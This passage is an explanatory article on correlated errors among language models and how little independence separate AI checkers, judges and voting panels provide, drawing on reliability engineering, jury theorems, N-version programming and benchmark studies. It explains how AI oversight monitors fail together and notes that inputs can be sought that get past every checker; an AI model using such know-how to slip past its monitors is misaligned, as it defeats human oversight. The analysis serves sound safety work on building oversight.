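# Correlated errors across language models and how much checking several models can provide

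## Why independence matters when one model checks another

Correlated errors are mistakes that two or more AI systems make on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. They matter for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because people increasingly use one model to check another. A company may use a second model to block a first model's harmful replies. A programmer may ask a GPT model to review code that a Claude model wrote, and a researcher may ask five models the same question and take the most common answer. A panel is a group of models that work on the same task and whose outputs are combined. A judge is a model that scores another model's output.

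People who use one model to check another hope that the second will catch what the first misses. Whether it does depends partly on how good each model is and partly on whether the models fail on different inputs, which is harder to measure.

### Redundancy as safety engineers draw it

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. One of their tools for it is the fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) sets out the method for NASA. The accident is at the top of the tree and the failures of single components are at the bottom, with logical gates between them. The event above an OR gate occurs if any one of the failures below it occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if every failure below it does. In the handbook's example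 of an AND gate, a circuit supplied by two fuel cells and a battery loses power only when all three have failed.

A cut set is any collection of component failures that together cause the accident. It is minimal if removing any one failure would leave a set that no longer causes the accident. The power supply has one minimal cut set, which contains three failures. Small cut sets are the ones to worry about, and IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* calls a minimal cut set with only one failure a single point of failure.

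Three AI checkers fit the same drawing. Suppose that three models each read the output of a fourth, that any one of them can block it, and that each misses 1 harmful output in 10. A harmful output reaches the user only if all three miss it, which is an AND gate with three inputs. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one checker makes a miss by another no more likely, the chances multiply:

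1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

Suppose three models check 1,000 harmful outputs in turn, and each would miss 100 if tested alone on all of them. If their errors are independent, the second checker misses 10 of the 100 that the first missed, and the third misses 1 of those 10. But the 100 outputs that got past the first checker are not a random sample of the original 1,000. One language model has already missed them, and another may well miss them too. If the second checker misses 50 of those 100 and the third misses 40 of those 50, then 40 harmful outputs get through instead of 1. Testing each checker separately would not reveal this difference, because each could still miss exactly 100 of the 1,000.

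The rule for combining verdicts matters too. Suppose each checker also blocks 1 in 10 harmless outputs by mistake. If any one of three independent checkers can veto an output, together they will block about 27% of harmless outputs, so an operator may prefer to require two votes out of three to block an output. The tree then has three minimal cut sets, one for each pair of checkers, and 28 in 1,000 harmful outputs get through even with full independence.

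### Common-cause failure

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan from the electricity grid. According to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, the emergency diesel generators started automatically and kept the cooling systems running. Then a tsunami flooded the station and disabled generators and other electrical equipment. Spare generators can keep a plant running when one breaks down, but they help much less when a single wave can reach them all.

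This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason. Besides natural disasters, Stamatelatos and colleagues list design flaws that inspectors overlooked, and check valves that someone installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed operating experience and risk studies of commercial nuclear plants and concluded that common-cause failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable.

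The NASA handbook gives an example with three redundant components that each fail 1 time in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a billion. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables all three at once, the chance of losing all three to a shared cause is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the independent figure. On the fault tree, the shared cause appears as a separate branch under an OR gate, beside the branch for independent failures. It adds a minimal cut set with only one member, which means the shared cause is enough by itself to make all three components fail.

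The same arithmetic applies to the AI checkers. If 1 in 10 of their misses has a shared cause, that cause alone lets through 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100 harmful outputs, which is ten times the 1 in 1,000 expected if the checkers were independent. Adding checkers doesn't lower this rate if the shared cause affects them too. A fourth checker would cut the independent estimate to 1 in 10,000, but the shared cause would still let through 1 in 100.

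### What language models have in common

One possible shared cause is the data developers use to train their models. A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set these numbers in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens, and software adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant, so developers use post-training to shape how it responds. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists among the post-training data example instructions, records of which responses people preferred, and data for reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that earns a high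 score.

Google published that summary because the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to describe their training data publicly. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running review by the AI Accountability Lab, records that enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

The overlap is clearest in pretraining data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both report more than 10 trillion tokens of text and list Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as a source. Both companies also crawl the public web themselves and obtain private datasets from third parties. Google names no public dataset but describes similar types of data, such as public web documents and computer code.

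Models also learn from text that other models wrote, a practice called distillation. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to produce synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, along with specialised models of its own and of third parties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its twin Mythos 5.1 mentions synthetic data "generated by other models" but does not name them. Distillation can pass an older model's mistakes to a newer one within the same company. Third-party models could also spread mistakes between companies, though OpenAI does not identify the ones it used.

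There is less evidence for post-training. OpenAI and its vendors create task data, some of it with experienced professionals. Anthropic uses workers from data work platforms to choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The two companies may well use some of the same vendors and even the same workers, but these documents don't show whether they do.

Outsiders also cannot measure how much the models' pretraining data overlaps. Common Crawl exists in many dated versions, and AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most providers cite the archive without giving the version. AIAL later gave the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+ for usefulness. The documents show that leading developers draw on some of the same sources, but not that their models make the same mistakes as a result, since developers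 filter and mix their data differently and post-train towards different ends.

### Three ways of being wrong together

People who say that two models "make the same mistakes" may mean any of three things. For example, the right answer to a multiple-choice question with options A to D might be B. If one model picks C and another picks D, this is a joint failure, meaning that both fail on the same input. If both pick C, they also share a wrong answer, and their agreement looks like confirmation. In the third case, one model picks C and a second model, asked to review that answer, approves it, perhaps without ever having tried the question itself.

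Voting can return the right answer even when most of the models are wrong, if their wrong answers differ. Suppose two of five models correctly answer B and the other three answer A, C and D. B still wins with two votes. Even if all five models are wrong, the user can see from a scattered vote that something is amiss. But if the three wrong models all pick C, the panel returns C by a majority and the user gets no such warning. Shared wrong answers are therefore what defeat voting, which is why Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

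Review fails when the checker passes another model's error, which can happen because both models make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the key for grading others, so the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself. A reviewer that reads the other model's reasoning can do better or worse than this. It may notice a missing step in a proof that it could not have written, or it may accept a fluent argument for a wrong answer that it had not chosen itself. Shared wrong answers are therefore a reason to suspect a reviewer, but their rate is not the rate at which the reviewer will fail.

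When safety filters can only block or pass an output, the distinctions largely disappear. A filter can miss a harmful output only by passing it, so checkers that fail together also give the same wrong verdict. In the calculation with three checkers, this joint failure is the only event that counts.

### The hope behind mixing models

The usual remedy is to choose models from different developers, because different data and designs should produce different mistakes. In April 2026, GitHub added a feature based on this idea, called Rubber Duck, to its command-line coding assistant. When a Claude model does the programming, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 criticises its plans and code. GitHub argued that a model reviewing its own work brings "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems from real projects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the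 GPT reviewer closed about three quarters of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude reviewer for GPT sessions and made GPT-5.5 the reviewer for Claude.

The result shows that a second model can catch important errors. In one case, the reviewer spotted a scheduler that would have started and exited immediately without running any jobs. The result is weaker evidence that diversity itself helps, because GitHub compared the pair with Sonnet alone and with Opus alone, and did not report a trial in which one Claude model reviewed another. Some of the gain might have come from having any second review, or from GPT-5.4's strength as a programmer.

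Choosing a checker from a different company may not guarantee much independence, either. In its guidance on deciding which nuclear components might fail from a common cause, the NRC warns that "a different manufacturer does not necessarily constitute a different design". Kim and colleagues similarly noted that people assumed variety in data, architecture and provider would keep language models from failing alike, but had little large-scale evidence for it. They compared more than 350 models and found substantial correlation in errors, including between models from different companies.

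If the three checkers' errors were fully independent, they would together let through 1 harmful output in 1,000. If all three missed exactly the same outputs, they would let through 1 in 10, and the second and third checkers would add nothing. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between, and where they fall may depend on the task, the choice of models, and whether someone is deliberately searching for inputs that get past them all.

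## The probability theory of checkers that fail together

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking several judges instead of one is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a yes-or-no question with one right answer. Suppose each member is right with the same probability, which is above one half, and the members' errors are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) explains that results of this kind form the technical core of one argument for democracy. They also seem to imply that enough mediocre AI checkers would make a nearly perfect panel. If each checker is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of five independent checkers is wrong 0.9% of the time,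 and a majority of eleven is wrong 0.03% of the time.

The proof shows how much this depends on independence. If k checkers are each right with probability α, then on average a share α of them is right. The majority is wrong only when the actual share is one half or less, so it is enough to show that in a large panel this share is rarely far from α.

Variance measures how far the share strays. The variance of a sum of votes has one term for each vote, α(1−α), plus a covariance for every ordered pair of votes, which measures how much the two move together. If the votes are independent, every covariance is zero. Only the k single terms remain, and dividing by k² turns the sum into a share:

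variance of the share = α(1−α)/k

If the votes are independent, the variance of the average vote shrinks towards zero as the number of checkers, k, grows, and the chance of a wrong majority shrinks with it. If they are not independent, the covariances stay in the sum and soon outnumber the individual variances. With ten checkers, the sum has 10 variances and 90 covariances.

### When two checkers both miss

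Return to the filters that each miss 1 harmful output in 10, and write p for that miss rate. Score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The product of two checkers' scores is 1 only when both miss, so the chance that both miss is the average of that product. Covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, p². Error correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the variance of a single score, p(1−p). Rearranging gives

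chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1−p)

If two checkers each miss a fraction p of harmful outputs and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a fraction p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the rate under independence, and the second is what correlation adds. When p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.4, a value of ρ chosen for illustration, both checkers miss 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6% of harmful outputs, compared with 1% under independence. The second checker therefore misses 46% of the harmful outputs that got past the first, although it misses only 10% of all harmful outputs.

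For a given ρ, the independent estimate is too low by a larger factor when the checkers are better. If each misses 1 output in 100 and ρ is still 0.4, about 0.41% of outputs get past both, which is 41 times the independent estimate of 0.01%.

When the two miss rates differ, p² becomes p₁p₂ and p(1−p) becomes the square root of p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂). Suppose one checker misses 10% of harmful outputs and a stronger one misses 2%. With ρ = 0.4, 1.88% of harmful outputs get past both, so the weaker checker catches almost nothing that the stronger one misses. For this pair, 0.4 is close to the maximum correlation of about 0.43, because two checkers with different miss rates cannot make identical errors.

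### Three checkers, and ten

For three or more checkers, p and ρ do not determine the chance that all of them miss, so calculating it requires an assumption about the outputs being checked. A common assumption is that each harmful output has its own miss rate, high for subtle outputs and low for blatant ones, and that the checkers miss any given output independently at that rate. The chance that all k checkers miss is then the average, over harmful outputs, of the miss rate raised to the power k.

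The Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, is a convenient way to describe how the miss rate varies across harmful outputs. With parameters a and b, its mean is a/(a+b) and the error correlation it produces is 1/(a+b+1). Setting a = 0.15 and b = 1.35 gives p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.4. More than half of harmful outputs then have a miss rate below 1%, but about 6% have a miss rate above 50%.

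The chance that all k checkers miss is a product of k fractions:

a/(a+b) × (a+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (a+k−1)/(a+b+k−1)

Three checkers all miss 0.1 × 0.46 × 0.614, or 2.8%, of harmful outputs, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. Each added checker misses a larger fraction of what the earlier ones missed, because each miss is further evidence that the output is hard to catch. A fourth checker misses 70% of what three have missed, and a tenth misses 87% of what nine have missed. All ten miss about 0.6% of harmful outputs, or 1 in 160, compared with 1 in 10 billion if they were independent.

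### The effective number of votes

The variance in Condorcet's proof also gives a quick measure of how much a correlated panel is worth. With the covariances left in, and with every pair equally correlated, the variance of the share of checkers that are wrong is

p(1−p) × (1 + (k−1)ρ)/k

For n independent checkers it would be p(1−p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

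effective number of votes = k/(1 + (k−1)ρ)

Statisticians call this the Kish formula, after Leslie Kish, who worked on surveys in which people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. With ρ = 0.4, three checkers are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 2.17. As k grows, the number of equivalent independent checkers approaches 1/ρ, so it can never exceed 2.5 in this case.

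The formula describes how noisy the panel's average verdict is, so it suits a panel whose scores are averaged, but it does not give the chance that every member misses. A hundred checkers have 2.46 effective votes, and raising the miss rate of 0.1 to that power suggests that about 0.3% of harmful outputs would get past all of them. Under the Beta distribution, the true figure is 0.03%.

### An error floor for panels of any size

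The error rate of a majority vote also has a lower limit. Under the same Beta distribution, a majority of three checkers is wrong about 8.1% of the time and a majority of five about 7.5%. Adding more checkers never brings the rate below 6.4%, which is the share of outputs that checkers miss more often than not, because a larger panel is more likely to be wrong on those outputs.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved a similar result for language models that judge statements true or false. In their model, each language model has a hidden score on each statement:

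Z = √ρ × U + √(1−ρ) × ξ

U is the same for every model and represents whatever makes the statement easy or hard for all of them. ξ is separate for each model and represents chance variation in that model's answer. Both follow the standard normal distribution. A model answers wrongly when its score falls below a threshold, which is set to match the model's actual error rate. This is called a one-factor model because U is the only thing the language models share.

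Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse operation, which turns a probability back into a value of z. A model with accuracy α has the threshold Φ⁻¹(1−α). In an unlimited panel the individual luck averages out, so only U decides whether most models are wrong. They are wrong when √ρ × U falls below the threshold, which happens with probability

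Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α)/√ρ)

No other way of combining the votes would do better than siding with the majority, because whatever the split, the majority is more likely to be right than wrong. For α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.4, the error floor is about 9%, less than half the 20% error rate of a single model. The theorem assumes that true and false statements are equally common, and that all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated.

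The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the hidden scores, which Turkmen and colleagues call latent, not the error correlation of the earlier sections. Errors are less correlated than the scores because an error shows only that a score fell below the threshold, not how far below. At accuracy 0.8, a latent correlation of 0.4 produces an error correlation of only about 0.23. Using a measured error correlation as ρ therefore makes the floor too low. Checkers that are wrong 10% of the time with an error correlation of 0.4 have a latent correlation of about 0.69, which gives a floor of 6.2%. Putting 0.4 straight into the formula would give 2.1%. When Turkmen and colleagues fitted their model to twelve language models, including GPT-5-chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average latent correlation on medical exam questions was 0.55.

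The floor applies to panels that vote. If any single checker can block an output, the chance that every checker misses a harmful one keeps falling in both of these models as the panel grows, though more harmless outputs get blocked too.

### The beta-factor method

Engineers who draw fault trees usually deal with dependence more bluntly. As in the NASA handbook's example, they assume that a fixed fraction of each component's failures has a cause that disables all the components at once, and they call this fraction β. (It has nothing to do with the Beta distribution.) The shared cause's branch of the tree then has probability βp, and the chance that all k fail is roughly

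βp + ((1−β)p)^k

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.4, the shared cause makes all the checkers miss together 4% of the time. Independent misses by all three checkers add 0.06³, or about 0.02%, and with ten checkers they add almost nothing. The chance that every checker misses is therefore about 4% with either three or ten checkers.

This is much more pessimistic than the 0.6% that the Beta distribution gave for ten checkers, because the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of lecture slides on the reliability of data centres, points out that in practice a shared cause sometimes disables only some of them. The model may be about right for a blind spot that every checker has, such as a language none of them can read. It is too pessimistic for a bad output that is merely hard to catch, because a tenth checker still has some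 chance of catching it.

The method also needs a value for β, which engineers can estimate for pumps and valves from years of operating records. Estimating it is harder for software. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to digital control systems in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. They look for both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, meaning whatever allows that cause to reach several components. Common training data could be such a mechanism for AI checkers, but an operator would still have to estimate β from harmful outputs that several checkers had missed.

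### Why separately built programs fail together

From the late 1970s, programmers had a similar hope for N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The cost of writing everything several times mostly confined the method to safety-critical systems. Now that language models write code cheaply, people have begun experimenting with it again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

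The early advocates reasoned that if teams worked separately, their programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this doesn't follow. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on input x. This is the difficulty of x. Two programs drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so on any particular input their failures are independent. But nobody knows in advance which input will come next. Averaged over all inputs,

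chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance of θ is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If difficulty varies, separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. This happens even if the teams shared nothing, because one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard. The variance of θ equals ρp(1−p) in the formula for two checkers, so the Beta calculation above is an instance of Eckhardt and Lee's model.

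Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and every program handles it correctly. The other four are rare and have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail about 0.003% of the time, but they actually both fail 0.37% of the time, more than a hundred times as often. A failure by one program means that the input was one of the four hard ones, on which a second program is much more likely to fail than usual.

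A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that programs fail independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, programs fail on average 2 times in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below 1 in a billion. With the varying difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs.

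Adding versions can even make a panel less reliable. If more than half of all possible programs fail on some input, a larger panel is more likely to get that input wrong. Eckhardt and Lee constructed one case in which seven versions were the best number and another in which a single version beat any panel. They also found that majority voting is on average at least as good as using one program if no input makes more than half of the possible programs fail. Users of language models would therefore want to know how often most models get the same question wrong.

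### Methods that fail on different inputs

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same population. Four years later, Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. Suppose that one team must use method A and another method B, for instance different programming languages or different ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty for every input, and

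chance that both fail = (average of θA × average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all harmful outputs are code and half are prose. Checker A misses 18% of the harmful code and 2% of the harmful prose, while checker B misses 2% of the code and 18% of the prose. Each misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each kind of output, both checkers miss 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36%, of harmful outputs, well below the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall. Under the same assumption, two separately built checkers of type A would both miss 1.64%.

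This result gives the best theoretical support for mixing models from different developers. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. The one dataset in which Littlewood and Miller found one came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they describe as rather contrived. A positive covariance smaller than the variance for a single method is more realistic. Diversity then helps, but the checkers still fail together more often than independent ones would.

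The quality of the methods matters as well as how different they are. Pairing a good method A with a very different but much worse method B can give a less reliable system than two programs built with A. Two middling methods that fail on different inputs can also beat any pair that includes the best method. Results for systems that need only one working program do not carry over to majority voting. Littlewood and colleagues report that it is possible to construct three methods, equally reliable on average, such that a two-out-of-three system that mixes them does worse than one whose programs all use the same method. A voting panel of different language models could in principle have the same problem.

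### Knight and Leveson's test

The best-known test of independence is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student's version had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between versions so that they would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared them with a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if any of 241 intermediate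 and final results differed from the reference program's.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The published test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 inputs with two or more failures, a tenth as many.

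Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures in the whole experiment would have been less than one.

Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem might be harder, as in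 Eckhardt and Lee's model, or that testing might catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections. The critics said that a casual classroom process with too little testing had produced poor programs. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiment with published failure rates, which averaged 27%. They acknowledged that the UCLA test inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The critics also pointed to a later UCLA study of six programs that had found very few identical faults. But that study had not tested whether the failures were independent, and different faults can make programs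 fail on the same input.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, also objected to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. They counted any input on which a majority of the programs failed (a joint failure), but he argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the faulty programs make similar errors (a shared wrong answer). The distinction matters when a disagreement can trigger a safe fallback. On the Airbus A310, for example, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. In Knight and Leveson's experiment the distinction made no difference, because voting again on each of the 241 results separately gave the same outcome.

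The objection about scale is harder to dismiss because the programs were at most about a thousand lines long, most of the students had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson themselves said the result might not extend to other applications. In a replication, however, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence.

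Voting still helped a great deal in Knight and Leveson's data, though much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Two-out-of-three systems failed on average about 40 times in a million, compared with 700 for single programs. The failure counts for the individual programs imply that independent failures would have lowered the voting systems' average to about 1 in a million. These figures are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

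### What a single correlation leaves out

The formulas above all summarise dependence in one number, ρ or β. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient could capture it, since the tendency to fail together probably varies from input to input. The running example supports their doubt. The table shows how often all the checkers in a panel miss the same harmful output, for four ways of spreading an average miss rate of 10%. The last three all have an error correlation of exactly 0.4.

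| How the miss rate varies over harmful outputs | Two checkers | Three checkers | Ten checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every output (independent errors) | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 46% for about a fifth of outputs, zero for the rest | 4.6% | 2.1% | 0.009% |
| Beta distribution | 4.6% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 100% for 4.3% of outputs, 6% for the rest | 4.6% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

Testing these checkers only in pairs would not distinguish the last three rows, but the chance that all ten checkers miss differs among those rows by a factor of more than 400. If the checkers miss independently on any given output, the second row gives the lowest chance possible for this average and correlation, and the fourth gives the highest, both for three checkers and for ten. The fourth row is the beta-factor model, with β raised slightly to about 0.43 to give a correlation of 0.4.

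The rows differ in how many outputs nearly every checker misses, and tests reveal little about these outputs because they are rare. Even with a million inputs, Knight and Leveson saw eight programs fail together only twice. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that a tester needs about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than 1 time in 1,000, and about 46,000 for 1 in 10,000. For a panel of AI checkers, the second figure means testing 46,000 harmful outputs, drawn from the same mix the panel will face in use, and having at least one checker catch each output.

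## Shared wrong answers on public benchmarks

Few operators have tens of thousands of labelled harmful outputs to test a panel on. Evidence from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, is easier to get. Some public leaderboards release every model's answers, so researchers can compare hundreds of models question by question without running them. The results show whether models tend to err together, but because most of the questions come from exams, researchers can't use them to predict how often a particular set of checkers will miss the same harmful output.

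### When both models are wrong

Kim and colleagues took their data from two leaderboards. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, 349 openly available models answered 12,032 questions. On Helm, a Stanford University project, 71 models from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answered 14,042 questions. Both leaderboards use versions of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects from law to astronomy. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option on average 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm.

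The often-quoted 60% means little without a baseline, because two models that guess will sometimes agree. How often depends on the number of options. On a true-or-false question, two wrong models always agree. Helm's questions have four options, so wrong models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers random agreement to 13%. A baseline like this comes from a null model, a statistical description of how much agreement to expect if the models were independent.

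Which leaderboard shows more agreement depends on how the figures are compared with their baselines. Agreement is 3.3 times the baseline on Hugging Face and 1.8 times on Helm. But agreement cannot exceed 100%, and measured as a share of the distance from the baseline to that limit, the rise is 34% on Hugging Face and 40% on Helm. The excess is large by either measure. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict, so the excess doesn't come from just a few closely related models.

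The 60% figure leaves out every question that only one of the two models missed, so it is not the share of their mistakes that they have in common. Kim and colleagues also measured agreement with those questions included. On either leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them missed. On the other 76% or so, their answers differed, and a user who compared them would have known that at least one was wrong.

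The third dataset had no answer options. Twenty models rated from 1 to 10 how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of these 1,800 combinations by hand. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and found that these differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because if a person rates a résumé too low, every model will seem to have rated it too high.

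### Which pairs agree most

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much agreement changes with each feature of a pair while the other features stay fixed. The first row below gives the estimated agreement for an ordinary pair when both models are wrong, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies | 40% | 60% |
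| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On Helm, which includes the big commercial models, agreement was associated far more strongly with the models' accuracy than with whether they shared a company. This is a problem for anyone who builds a panel from each company's best model, because using different companies goes with about 2 points less agreement, while using two strong models instead of two average ones goes with nearly 14 points more. Similarly, in the résumé ratings, models whose ratings were closer to the human ones had more strongly correlated errors, and the effect of sharing a company was too small to distinguish from zero.

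These features explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm. Some of the remaining agreement is easy to explain. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both missed, and one of them extended the other's line to read images as well as text. The agreement between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 is harder to explain. Both were wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions, or roughly 3,100, and they chose the same wrong option on all but about four of those (99.87%). Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Agreement that close suggests a common origin, though the answers alone are not enough to identify it. An operator relying on company names would have counted these as two independent checkers.

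### From error consistency to CAPA

Agreement when both models are wrong leaves out how often they are both wrong in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that covered both. They began with error consistency, which earlier researchers had devised to compare the mistakes of image-recognition software with those of people. It counts the questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and corrects for the number expected from their accuracy alone. If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂,

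expected = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)

error consistency = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, while two that are each right half the time will do so on only 50%. Without it, accurate models would seem similar just because they are accurate. When the two accuracies are equal, error consistency equals the error correlation ρ.

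Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 70, both are wrong on 10, and each is the only one right on another 10. They are therefore both right or both wrong on 80% of the questions, compared with the 68% (0.64 + 0.04) expected if their errors were independent. Error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

That result would be the same whether or not the models chose the same wrong options on the 10 questions that both missed. In other words, error consistency measures joint failures and ignores shared wrong answers. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), counts two models as agreeing only if they give the same answer. Its null model assumes that a wrong model is equally likely to choose any wrong option, so on questions with n options

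expected = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)/(n−1)

and the rest of the formula is unchanged. If the two models in the example chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 10 questions, they agreed on 76 questions in all. The expected figure is 65.3%, and CAPA is 0.107/0.347, or 0.31. If they had chosen the same option on all 10, it would be 0.42.

If the two models had never chosen the same wrong option, CAPA would still be 0.13, because it also counts shared correct answers as similarity. Both models are right on 70 questions, whereas independence predicts 64. A positive value therefore shows that models succeed and fail on the same questions more than chance predicts, but it does not prove that they share wrong answers.

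The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its top answer. Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If one model puts 51% on B and 49% on C, and another puts 49% on B and 51% on C, they are nearly the same, and the sum is about 50%. Comparing only their top answers would give zero. To calculate the agreement expected from independent models, CAPA replaces each model's accuracy with the average probability it gives to the right option. CAPA runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

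### The rise with capability

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its band. They left out pairs from the same developer, because developers often build one model from another, which would make the two alike.

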